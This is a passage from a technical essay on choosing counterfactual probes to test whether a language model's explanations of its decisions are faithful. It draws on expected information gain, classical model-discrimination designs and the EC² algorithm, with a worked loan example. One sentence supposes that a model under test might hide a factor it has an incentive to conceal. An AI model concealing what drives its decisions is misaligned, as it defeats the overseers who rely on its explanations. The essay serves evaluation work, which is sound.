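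Language models also write usable probes more reliably for some tasks than for others. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new inputs for each explanation, and human annotators counted an input as usable if it contained everything the explanation relied on. They accepted 74 of 76 inputs for news summaries but 52 of 90 for medical advice. An explanation of a summary might be that it should include the key event, and almost any news story has one. A medical explanation might depend on nasal discharge, frequent sneezing and symptoms lasting over three months, and a new patient has to have all of them. Nearly all the rejected medical inputs had between 40% and 80% of the required details.

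Writing more candidates did not help much. In a separate test on medical advice, going from three inputs per explanation to ten increased the total from 90 to 300, but the number of usable inputs rose only from 41 to 95. Their variety rose from 0.19 to 0.23 on the generality scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

If a probe is usable only when every stated reason is present, no probe in the pool removes one. The pool then has the same gap as the loan applications that all keep the debt above 40%, so testing with it can't show that some other fact would have been enough.

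### Changing what a question assumes

Hong and Roth's main interest was in whether the source of the probes affects the result. They compared three sets of questions written freely by language models with four kinds of edit based on pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words:

- A presupposition flip changes a background condition. "Can you substitute the pins in a bowling alley lane with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars?" becomes a question about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.
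- A lexical substitution replaces a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- A scalar adjustment makes a quantity or degree stronger or weaker, so "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- Contextualization adds facts that the question left unstated. "Is this animal a good pet?" now begins by saying that the animal is a large wild tiger.

They applied these to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. In the table, the size of an edit is the number of word changes relative to the length of the question. The last two columns show how often 28 people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers.

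| Source of probes | Size of edit | Answer changed | People, without explanation | People, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (three sets) | 0.63–0.78 | 50–53% | 46–58% | 47–58% |
| Presupposition flip | 1.48 | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Lexical substitution | 0.20 | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 0.18 | 40% | 82% | 84% |
| Contextualization | 1.26 | 35% | 76% | 82% |

Lexical substitution, which changes a word or two, altered the answer more often than adding a sentence or two of context. This is only partly an advantage, because the procedure was supposed to replace a term with a synonym or a broader term, and a true synonym shouldn't change the answer. The 40% rate of changed answers suggests that many substitutions changed the meaning, or that the models were unstable.

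People predicted the model's answers best on the edits that changed the answer least often. Many participants expected the model to repeat its first answer, and they were usually right when the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase. An explanation can do little to improve predictions on such probes.

People did worse than chance on presupposition flips, so an explanation had plenty of room to help, but it barely did. The Oscars example shows why. GPT-4 had explained that the statuettes have the wrong shape and weight, and that using them as pins would probably damage them. The probe removes the first objection but leaves the second, so people can't tell from the explanation how the model will answer. Testers who want a clear result would have to remove both objections or use a separate probe for each.

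The human results can't support a ranking of the methods. Contextualization had the largest gain from explanations, six percentage points, but with only 100 questions per type, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors, and concluded that pragmatic edits tend to give more stable gains than freely written questions. Some of the figures behind this conclusion cannot be right. With GPT-4's after-the-fact explanations and lexical substitutions, for example, the stronger predictor is reported to have got 56.1% of all questions right, but it made a guess on only 52.8% of them, and abstentions counted as wrong. If the guess rates and the accuracy of the guesses are correct, the gain from the explanations is about 17 points rather than the reported 25.5, which puts it below the gains of 18.5 to 19.9 points for the freely written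 sets. The study makes a good case that the source of the probes affects how useful an explanation appears, but it doesn't establish which source is best.

### Real neighbouring cases

The surest way to get a probe that describes a possible case is to take it from real data. Mayne and colleagues built most of their probes from existing tables of patients, employees and bank customers. They grouped numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and removed duplicate records. For each case, they looked for others that differed in at most two features, and skipped the case if they found fewer than ten. They balanced each group of similar cases by true outcome, so that it included, for example, patients with and without heart disease.

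This avoids impossible patients and underpaid executives, but a real dataset can lack cases that testers need. If loan officers write "doubtful" only about applicants with low incomes, no real application can show what the model does with a high income and that note. Testers have to write that application themselves and accept that it is unusual. Requiring ten neighbours also excludes rare cases, where a model's behaviour may be hardest to explain. Grouping numbers into ranges hides thresholds. If all debts between 30% and 50% of income fall in one range, testers can't use the pool to tell a 40% cut-off from a 35% one.

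For text without a table of features, a neighbour can be another question about the same document. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair written by people about the same Wikipedia passage. They explained a small model's answer to one question and had GPT-5 mini predict the model's answer to the other. They did this for three small models, using the same pairs for every type of explanation. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17, and a short justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5.

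The short justifications may be better than this makes them look. A question drawn at random from the same passage can be about something quite different, and reasoning that restates more of the passage is more likely to cover it. In one successful case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which any careful reader could have found. Two questions from the same document may be only loosely related, so testers should also check that the explanation is relevant to the new question.

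### Counterfactuals the model proposes itself

Testers can also ask the model under test what edit to the input would have changed its answer. The reply provides both a probe and a prediction that the model will answer the edited input differently.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven models on six datasets. In one arithmetic problem, a boy fills a box with sweets, starting with 2 pounds of jelly beans. A Llama model correctly worked out that the final weight was 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem, the model answered 26.

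On such arithmetic problems, no model reached its own target more than 13% of the time. The models succeeded much more often on simpler tasks, reaching the target in 42% to 99% of cases when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

These figures come from a fresh conversation, in which the model could not see the original problem or the target. With the earlier exchange still visible, success on the arithmetic problems ranged from 17% to 86%, and one Mistral model rose from 0% to 86%. The models presumably picked up the target from the conversation. Each probe should therefore run in a new conversation, because otherwise it may measure the model's recall of the target.

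Newer and larger models probably do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. They used only film reviews and sentence pairs, so the trend may not hold for harder tasks.

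These edits can succeed often and still be poor probes. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study, the successful edits to film reviews changed between 42% and 80% of the text on average. If a model turns a hostile review into a glowing one, almost any sensible rule predicts a new answer, so the edit is as uninformative as the loan application with all three facts improved.

Smaller edits tied to a stated reason are more useful. Kalyvas and colleagues asked each model first to name the evidence behind its answer and then to change only that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, but they changed the answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues count this against the method because they judge an edit by whether it flips the answer. But the failures are useful for testing an explanation. If the model names a phrase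 as its reason and gives the same answer when the phrase changes, either the phrase wasn't decisive or something else in the text was enough without it.

Even so, testers shouldn't let the model under test write the whole pool of probes. It is unlikely to propose changing a factor whose influence it doesn't detect, or one that it has an incentive to hide.

### One change or several

Most of these methods can change one fact or several at once, but single changes are better for locating a cause. If only the officer's note differs between two applications and the model reliably decides them differently, the note caused the difference. The probe of Claude Sonnet 4.5's income prediction changed race and marital status together. Two more probes, each changing only one of them, would help show which mattered.

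But an explanation can pass every single-fact test and still be incomplete. For example, the unlisted loan rule declines when high debt is combined with a low income or a bad note. It departs from the explanation only when the tester both raises the income and removes the note. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier tests for changing one concept at a time.

When two facts may interact, testers can run all four combinations and compare the rates of "decline", written here as r:

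interaction = r(original) − r(income raised) − r(note removed) + r(both)

If the explanation is right, all four rates are 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Under the rule just described, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either fact alone keeps the decision unchanged. If the model declined only when the income was low *and* the note was bad, either change alone would get the loan approved, and the interaction would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. Real rates will fall between 0 and 1, but an interaction far from zero means the effect of one fact depends on the other.

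The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten facts that can each take one other value allow 10 single changes, 45 pairs and 1,023 possible edits in all. Larger edits are also more likely to fall outside the explanation's range, and Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became less helpful as the permitted number of changes grew. A reasonable pool for ten facts would contain every single or double change that passes the conditions above, at most 55, and larger combinations only where a rival on the list predicts that they matter.

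## Ranking probes by expected information gain

Ten facts can give a pool of 55 probes, and a tester may want to run only five or six. It helps to estimate in advance how much the tester will learn from each probe. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to measure this in his 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He took the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and used it to plan experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. A tester usually wants to decide whether the explanation is faithful, but the measure still works if that verdict is what the tester wants to learn.

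### Entropy and its expected reduction

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none.

Let V be what the tester wants to learn and y the model's answer to a probe. The tester doesn't know the answer yet, so the calculation covers every possible answer and weights each by its probability:

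expected information gain = H(V) − average over y of H(V | y)

A single answer can leave the tester less sure than before, but on average an answer never does.

In this form, the tester has to update every probability for every possible answer to every probe. A little algebra gives something easier. Entropy is itself an average of −log₂ p, so the formula above is the same as

expected information gain = average of log₂ [p(V | y) ÷ p(V)]

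By Bayes' rule, p(V | y) ÷ p(V) equals p(y | V) ÷ p(y). Substituting one for the other and separating the logarithm again gives

expected information gain = H(y) − average over V of H(y | V)

Expected information gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of each rule's prediction. The first term, H(y), is how unsure the tester is about the model's answer. The second is how unsure the tester would still be, on average, after learning the rule. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from the rules disagreeing.

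Without the subtraction, a tester who picks the probe with the least predictable answer may choose one with no expected information gain. Suppose a probe describes two identical applicants and says that the bank can lend to only one of them. None of the loan rules favours either applicant, so each rule predicts 50/50. The averaged prediction is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way answer. But each rule's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The answer can't count for or against any rule, however often the tester repeats the probe.

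### The loan probes, in bits

The four loan rules are to decline for high debt (F, the explanation), low income (R1), a "doubtful" note (R2), or high debt together with that note (R3). To keep the arithmetic short, we give F a probability of 1/2 and each rival 1/6, leave out "none of these", and assume the model follows its rule in 90% of runs. The tester wants to know whether F is right.

For the probe that only lowers the debt, the chance of "decline" is 10% if F is true. If F is false, the chance is 90% under R1, 90% under R2 and 10% under R3, which averages 63%. The average over both cases is 37%, and a 37/63 split has an entropy of 0.95 bits. The 10% and 63% predictions have entropies of 0.47 and 0.95 bits, which average 0.71. The expected information gain is 0.95 − 0.71 = 0.24 bits.

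| Change to the application | "Decline" if F is true | "Decline" if F is false | Entropy of averaged prediction | Average entropy of predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher debt | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Lower debt | 10% | 63% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Higher income | 90% | 63% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| No note | 90% | 37% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Lower debt, higher income | 10% | 37% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
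| Lower debt, no note | 10% | 37% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Higher income, no note | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All three changed | 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

(The gains use unrounded figures, so some differ by 0.01 from the subtraction shown.)

The best probe changes both the income and the note while keeping the debt at 45% of income. Whatever the model's output, the tester ends up 90% sure of the verdict. With 10% noise, the earlier pair of probes, one lowering the debt and the other removing the note, gives 0.50 bits of information about the verdict. This is slightly less than the single combined probe gives, because a noisy answer to either probe in the pair can point to the wrong rule.

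An informative probe keeps the stated cause and changes facts the explanation leaves out. F then predicts the same answer, while a rival that requires any of the changed facts predicts a new one. Lowering the debt is less than half as informative because R3 also requires a high debt and so makes the same prediction as F.

A failure on the best probe doesn't show which rival is correct. If the model approves the application, the probability of F falls from 50% to 10% and that of each rival rises from 17% to 30%, so the three rivals remain equally likely. Finding the actual rule takes more probes, such as lowering the debt alone.

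The lesson also depends on which rivals are on the list. Adding a rule that declines if debt is above 40% *or* the note says "doubtful", and giving each of the four rivals a probability of 1/8, lowers the gain from the combined probe to 0.30 bits, because with the debt still at 45% the new rule predicts "decline", just as F does. The gain from lowering the debt alone rises to the same 0.30 bits, because the new rule still predicts "decline" and F doesn't. Against rivals in which either cause is enough, the tester needs the opposite edit, which removes the stated cause and leaves everything else unchanged.

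### Older ways of telling models apart

Chemical engineers faced the same problem when several equations could describe how a reaction proceeds and each experiment was expensive. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, trace the earliest recorded criterion for choosing an experiment to Hunter and Reiner, who in 1965 proposed running the one on which the models' predictions differ most. Their criterion is still popular because it is simple.

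Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, developed a procedure that recalculates which experiment best discriminates between the models after each result. They objected to Hunter and Reiner's criterion because it ignores how reliable the predictions are. The objection also applies to yes-or-no answers. If two equally probable rules predict "decline" with probabilities of 50% and 60%, one run is expected to yield 0.007 bits. If the probabilities are 90% and 100%, the gap is the same, but the expected yield is 0.052 bits, about seven times as much.

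Box and Hill's own criterion starts from the expected change in entropy. With continuous measurements that quantity is hard to calculate exactly, as *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) also notes for its own problem, so they maximized an upper bound on it instead. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another:

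KL(P‖Q) = sum over answers of P(answer) × log₂ [P(answer) ÷ Q(answer)]

For two hypotheses, A and B, the bound is

P(A) × P(B) × [KL(A‖B) + KL(B‖A)]

With more hypotheses, the tester sums the same expression over every pair. For the question of whether F is right, the bound is 1.27 bits for the combined loan probe, 0.53 for lowering the debt or removing the note, and 0.16 for raising the income. The order matches that of the exact gains, but 1.27 can't be a real gain because the tester has only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. Olofsson and colleagues mention a complaint from 1970 that maximizing an upper bound is strange. The bound also becomes infinite if one rule gives an answer zero probability and another doesn't. With answers like "approve" and "decline", the exact gain is easy to compute, so testers have no reason to use the bound.

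Atkinson and Fedorov's T-optimality (1975) works differently. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) summarizes the idea: hold one model fixed, adjust the other until it imitates the fixed model as closely as it can, and experiment where the largest difference remains. In the notation of probes, the tester chooses the set that maximizes

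T = minimum over the rival's settings of the sum, over probes, of (share of runs on the probe) × (F's prediction − rival's prediction)²

This is useful when a rival has an adjustable threshold. Suppose the tester suspects an income rule but doesn't know its cut-off. Raising the income to $50,000 may not separate the rule from F, because F still predicts "decline" and so does an income rule with a cut-off of $60,000. The original application and the one with lower debt make a better pair. They have the same income, so an income rule gives both the same answer whatever its cut-off, while F predicts different answers.

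Expected information gain can also handle this case if the tester lists several cut-offs as separate rivals and gives each a probability. An explanation is a natural choice for the fixed model in T-optimality, which needs no probabilities. But without them, a far-fetched rival can shape the test as much as a plausible one. The squared difference also suits measurements with normally distributed errors better than it suits approvals and refusals. A later version, KL-optimality, uses the KL divergence instead.

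Olofsson and colleagues describe another complaint about Box and Hill's criterion, that it gives high scores to experiments that sort the models into clusters without distinguishing the models inside each one. The combined loan probe does this, with F on one side and all three rivals on the other. This is a drawback for a chemist who needs the one correct equation, but an advantage for a tester who only needs a verdict.

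These methods also apply to explanations because identifying which facts drive a decision is a way of determining which model is right. *Design of follow up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation* makes the same connection for experiments meant to find the factors that most influence a system.

### When a language model supplies the predictions

Anyone can work out what the loan rules predict, but an explanation such as "the applicant's finances looked unstable" requires someone to judge how likely each application is to be declined if the explanation is true. A language model can supply these probabilities.

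Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, showed how to do this for the game 20 Questions. One language model knows the target, which is an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and another tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Each turn has four steps:

1. The questioner lists possible targets, drops any that contradict earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. It writes a set of candidate questions.
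3. For every question and every target, it estimates the probability of a "yes".
4. A program calculates the expected information gain of each question, and the questioner asks the best one.

If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of "yes" for the N targets, and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the estimate is

expected information gain ≈ h(average of the pₙ) − average of the h(pₙ)

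Choudhury and colleagues read the probabilities from the model's scores for the words "yes" and "no" wherever they can. This gives a less noisy estimate than sampling answers and counting them.

They illustrate the formula with made-up figures for a game about celebrities. "Is this person European?" has an averaged entropy of 0.97 bits, and only 0.17 bits remain once the person is known, so the gain is 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a gain of only 0.01. Its averaged entropy is 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits remain once the person is known, because knowing that the person is Barack Obama, for example, hardly helps to answer it.

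The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target, out of 100 targets of each kind.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Judged for itself which candidate was most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Took the candidate with the least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Took the candidate with the highest expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
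| The same, but without dropping contradicted targets | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across all six models tested, choosing questions by full information gain beat choosing those with the least predictable answers in every category, by an average of 13 percentage points. Both parts of the formula use the same probabilities, so the subtraction requires no extra estimates. In a second task, where the questioner had to learn a person's taste in films, choosing questions with the least predictable answers was no better than letting the model write its own. Answers about taste are noisier than answers about animals, and a language model's decisions can be noisy too.

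The comparison with the models' own judgement matters more for testers. When the six models were told to pick the most informative probe from the same candidates, they did 32 points worse on average than the calculation. Newer models may do better, but the calculation takes little compute, so testers have little reason to rely on a model's judgement instead.

Probes of an explanation can be ranked the same way, with rules in place of targets and probes in place of questions. For each pair, the predictor estimates how likely a model that follows the rule is to decline the application. An explanation with 30 rivals and a pool of 55 probes needs 31 × 55 = 1,705 predictions. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), which also chooses experiments by expected information gain, suggests a way to reduce this computation. It writes some hypotheses as program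 code and leaves others in ordinary language, for which a language model estimates the probabilities. F and its rivals are each one line of code, so running them takes almost no computation.

Choudhury and colleagues ask the model for the probability of an answer given the target. When they instead had the model guess targets from an imagined answer, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 93% to 70% on animals and from 64% to 26% on things. They argue that a language model's uncertainty is more trustworthy over a short list of answers than over an open-ended set of hypotheses. The set of possible rules is also open-ended, so testers should likewise ask for the probability of an answer given a rule.

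Dropping contradicted hypotheses is riskier with rules than with celebrities. A model that follows its rule 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of matching it on ten answers in a row, so a tester who crossed out every rule at its first mismatch would usually lose the true one. Choudhury and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping a target only when an observed answer was sufficiently improbable, but updating each rule's probability with Bayes' theorem is safer.

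### Has anyone done this with explanations?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have carried out the full process of ranking probes of free-text explanations by expected information gain, but the parts exist separately. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) writes hypotheses as sentences, updates their probabilities after each experiment, and chooses experiments by information criteria. Its task resembles Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule by building arrangements of pieces and learning whether each one fits. The task is also close to Wason's experiment with number triples. The paper's model matched human players well only under the assumption that they also considered fuzzy rules, which hold most of the time. The 90% in the loan example is the same kind of assumption.

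Studies of language models' explanations have not chosen their probes by expected information gain. Mayne and colleagues give every neighbouring case equal weight. Karvonen and colleagues come closer to that approach with CHIVE, a system in which an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, tests 5 to 15 edits of a prompt to identify what caused a surprising answer.

In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and said that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Because the renaming left the arithmetic unchanged, it separated "the model can't do the arithmetic" from "the names misled it" about as well as one probe could. A good investigator can evidently find such edits without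 calculating expected information gain, and nobody seems to have measured how many runs the calculation would have saved.

Several newer systems might make the calculation more practical. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) train a model by rewarding it for asking questions with a high expected gain and for guessing correctly. The trained model asks good questions without calculating the gain, and running it takes less than a twenty-fifth of the compute BED-LLM needs. It did better than BED-LLM in two of four comparisons. Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, but added only 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points for one with 14 billion. The training would hardly be worthwhile for testing a few explanations, but it might be for thousands.

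### When the predictions are wrong

The calculated gain can be wrong if the predictions used to compute it are wrong. Suppose the tester runs the best loan probe, but the editor forgets to raise the debt in dollars along with the income. F then predicts "approve", like every rival, so the true gain is zero, but the tester still believes it is 0.53 bits. If F is the model's rule, the model will probably approve the loan, and the tester will then conclude with 90% confidence that a faithful explanation is unfaithful.

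Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain that expected information gain is fragile because it uses the assumed predictions twice, first to weight the possible answers and then to update beliefs after each one. A mistake in the predictions for a probe can therefore put that probe at the top of the ranking.

Their remedy imagines an opponent who may alter the assumed probabilities, within a set limit, so as to make each probe as uninformative as possible. The tester picks the probe that does best against this opponent. The solution also changes how the tester should update beliefs:

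new probability ∝ old probability × (probability of the answer under the rule)^α

Here α lies between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating and the answer's effect shrinks to zero as α approaches 0. With α = 0.5, an approval on the best loan probe lowers the probability of F from 50% to 25%, instead of 10%. The robust gains are 0.32 bits for the combined probe, 0.13 for lowering the debt or removing the note, and 0.04 for raising the income, so the ranking of the probes stays the same.

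This caution helps when many predictions are slightly off. It wouldn't correct for the forgotten debt figure, which would still leave the tester 75% sure of the wrong verdict. Only checking the edit would catch that mistake. The tester also has to choose α, and so decide how far to trust the predictions, before seeing any answers.

The probabilities that language models state can be unreliable. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of real biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol could often rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but by the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, neither was significantly better than always saying 50%. The models tested also tended to overreact to new evidence,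 and the order of the evidence affected their conclusions. These two problems are a good reason to use a language model only for the predictions and to update the probabilities with a formula.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a small open model, Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities. When choosing which experiment to look at next, it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. Part of this advantage may come from how the experiments were chosen, because Ibis0's probabilities were used to calculate expected gain, while the frontier models were simply prompted to choose. Testers can check a predictor's calibration on earlier probes. If it gave "decline" a 90% chance on twenty of them under a rule the testers now trust, and it is well calibrated, the model should have declined about eighteen.

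Predictors can also err systematically. Poché and colleagues found that they often rely on general knowledge of the task. A predictor that is given R2 but also relies on a general assumption that richer applicants get loans will lean towards "approve" whenever the income rises. If it does this for every rule, its predictions become more alike and the calculated gains shrink. Telling the predictor to apply the rule even where it seems foolish may help, and writing the rule as code removes the problem.

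Another defence is to spread the runs over several probes. In *Robust discrimination designs*, Wiens (2009) compares two curves that describe how a response rises and levels off. If both curves are exactly right, the most powerful test takes all 20 measurements at the point where the curves differ most, and it detects the difference 73% of the time for measurement errors of a certain size. If each curve may be slightly wrong, the best plan in one of his examples spreads the measurements over ten points, some near the original one and some at the far end of the range. That plan still detects the difference 54% of the time in the worst case he allows for.

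Concentrating on one point has another drawback. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) notes that designs for telling models apart tend to use few distinct points, which makes it hard to check anything else about the models. In the loan case, the tester could use incomes of $50,000, $65,000 and $80,000 and replace "doubtful" with a neutral remark in some versions, instead of running one combined probe 20 times. If one edit has a hidden flaw, its results will probably differ from those of the other versions.

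### When the true rule isn't on the list

Expected information gain compares only the rules on the list. If all the rules predict the same answer to a probe, its expected gain is zero, even though a surprising answer would show that the list is incomplete. Wiens makes the same criticism of the older criteria, including T-optimality, which all assume that one of the rival models has the correct form.

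Keeping some probability for "none of these" helps a little. With the priors from the earlier example (F 40%, R1 and R2 10% each, R3 20%, "none of these" 20%), a 50/50 prediction for "none of these", and 90% reliability for the rest, the application with all three facts changed has a gain of 0.02 bits about whether F is right. The combined probe still ranks first, with 0.34 bits. A tester who always ran the top-ranked probe would rarely test cases where the listed rules agree, so it makes sense to reserve a few runs for probes chosen some other way.

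Testers can also use the answers they already have to detect that their list is missing a rule. Box and Hill's procedure compares candidate models only with each other, so it favors the best of them even if all are wrong. Olofsson and colleagues describe an alternative from the 1980s that tests each candidate against the data and rejects any whose errors are too large to be noise, even if none survive. Suppose the AI model declines the combined loan application in 60 of 100 runs. F predicts about 90 refusals and each named rival about 10, so this test rejects all four rules. Bayesian updating over the same four rules would instead make F nearly certain, because 60 is closer to 90 than to 10.

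*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bayesian updating over a fixed set of candidates can't recover one missing from the set, however much data arrives. In the paper's system, a language model proposes equations for an unknown process. A separate program fits them to the data, updates each equation's probability and identifies where its predictions fall short. The language model uses these results to propose new equations, and the system then picks the next experiment by expected information gain. It had the lowest final prediction error on all four of the paper's benchmarks of simulated scientific problems.

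Yuh and colleagues calculate the gain over the form of the equation and its numerical settings together, and split it into two parts:

total gain = gain about the form + gain about the settings within each form

For the loan, the form might be "decline if debt is above some share of income", and the setting would be 40%. From an application with debt at 39%, a tester could learn a lot about the cut-off but almost nothing about whether the note matters. In their experiments, the combined gain led to better results than either part alone, but they wanted accurate predictions everywhere. A tester who suspects that an explanation has left out a cause should rank probes by expected information gain about the form, and return to the exact cut-off only if the verdict depends on it.

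## Choosing probes when only the verdict matters

The best loan probe can give strong evidence against the explanation without revealing which rival is correct. That is enough for an auditor who only has to accept or reject the explanation, but developers who want to correct it may need a different probe that identifies the exact rule.

Suppose the model always follows its rule. Suppose also that the rule stated in the explanation has a probability of 0.4 and six rival rules have 0.1 each. On probe A, the stated rule predicts "decline" and all six rivals predict "approve". On probe B, the stated rule and one rival predict "decline", and the other five rivals predict "approve".

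| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model approves | 60% | 50% |
| Information about the exact rule | 0.97 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Information about the verdict | 0.97 bits | 0.61 bits |

Probe A settles the verdict whichever answer the model gives, while probe B settles it only if the model approves. Otherwise, the stated rule has a probability of 80%, one rival remains, and the auditor needs another probe. But an auditor who maximises information about the exact rule picks B, because its even split gives the most information. Finding the exact rule would take at least 2.6 probes on average, even with a perfect pool of probes.

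Trying to identify the exact rule when only the verdict matters can take many extra probes. In what is essentially an example from *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010), there are 100 equally likely rules, and each probe singles out one of them. The probe that singles out the stated rule settles the verdict at once. To someone looking for the exact rule, all 100 probes look equally good, and working through them could take about 50 probes on average.

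When the explanation states one exact rule and answers aren't noisy, you can rank probes more simply by the total probability of the rivals that predict a different answer from the stated rule. The total is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is the better choice. This ranking always matches the ranking by information about the verdict.

The shortcut doesn't work when several rules would make the explanation true. For example, "The applicant's debt was too high" gives no cut-off, so it fits rules with cut-offs of 35%, 40% and 45%. Information about the verdict can also be a poor guide for choosing probes in such cases.

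### Probes that are useful only together

Suppose a model declines a loan with the explanation that the applicant's sex made no difference. A tester then writes a new, borderline application in two versions, one from a man and one from a woman. The model might decline both, approve both, decline only the man or decline only the woman. Assume each outcome has a probability of 1/4. The first two fit the explanation and the others contradict it.

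The man's application alone gives no information about the verdict, because either answer leaves one pattern that fits and one that doesn't, with equal probability. The same is true of the woman's application, but the two together determine the verdict. A tester who always runs the probe that gives the most information about the verdict would choose any probe that gives 0.01 bits before either of these.

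Golovin and colleagues prove that choosing the most informative test at each step can take far more tests than necessary. In one version of their construction, a tester must find the right class among 1,024, each containing two hypotheses. One test reveals the setting of a hidden switch. Ten others each reveal one binary digit of the class number, but only to a tester who knows that setting. Those 11 tests are enough to identify the class, but none of them gives any information about it when run first. A tester who maximises information about the class at each step therefore ignores them and checks the classes one at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average.

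### Cutting edges between classes

Golovin and colleagues call the general task the equivalence class determination problem. The tester sorts the possible rules into classes and wants to know only which class contains the true one. For a verdict, the classes are "faithful" and "unfaithful". Their algorithm, EC² (short for Equivalence Class Edge Cutting), works as follows:

1. Draw each rule as a point, and join two points with a line, called an edge, if the rules are in different classes.
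2. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of the two rules' prior probabilities.
3. For each probe, calculate the total weight of the edges that its answer is expected to cut. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the rules at its ends.
4. Run the probe with the highest expected cut (divided by its cost, if costs differ), and repeat until no edges are left.

Rules in the same class have no edge between them, so separating one rival from another adds nothing to a probe's score. In the first example, six edges, each with a weight of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, join the stated rule to its rivals. Probe A cuts all six whatever the model answers, so it scores 0.24. Probe B cuts all six if the model approves but only five if it declines, so it scores 0.22 on average. EC² therefore selects Probe A.

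With two classes, nobody has to list the edges. The weight still to be cut is

(prior probability of the faithful rules still possible) × (prior probability of the unfaithful rules still possible)

These are the original probabilities, and the tester doesn't rescale them after each answer. In the example about sex, the starting weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After the man's application, one pattern of each kind remains, so the weight falls to 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. EC² scores the probe by this drop, 0.19, even though the probe gives no information about the verdict. If the tester had rescaled the probabilities, the weight would still be 0.25 and the probe would score 0.

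### What the guarantee says

Choosing the probe that looks best at each step is a greedy method, which can miss probes whose value appears only later. EC² limits this risk because its score is adaptively submodular, meaning that a probe's expected benefit never grows as other answers come in. The woman's application scores 0.19 at the start and 0.06 after the man's, while the information it provides about the verdict rises from 0 to 1 bit.

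Golovin and colleagues used this property to show that EC² costs on average at most

2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

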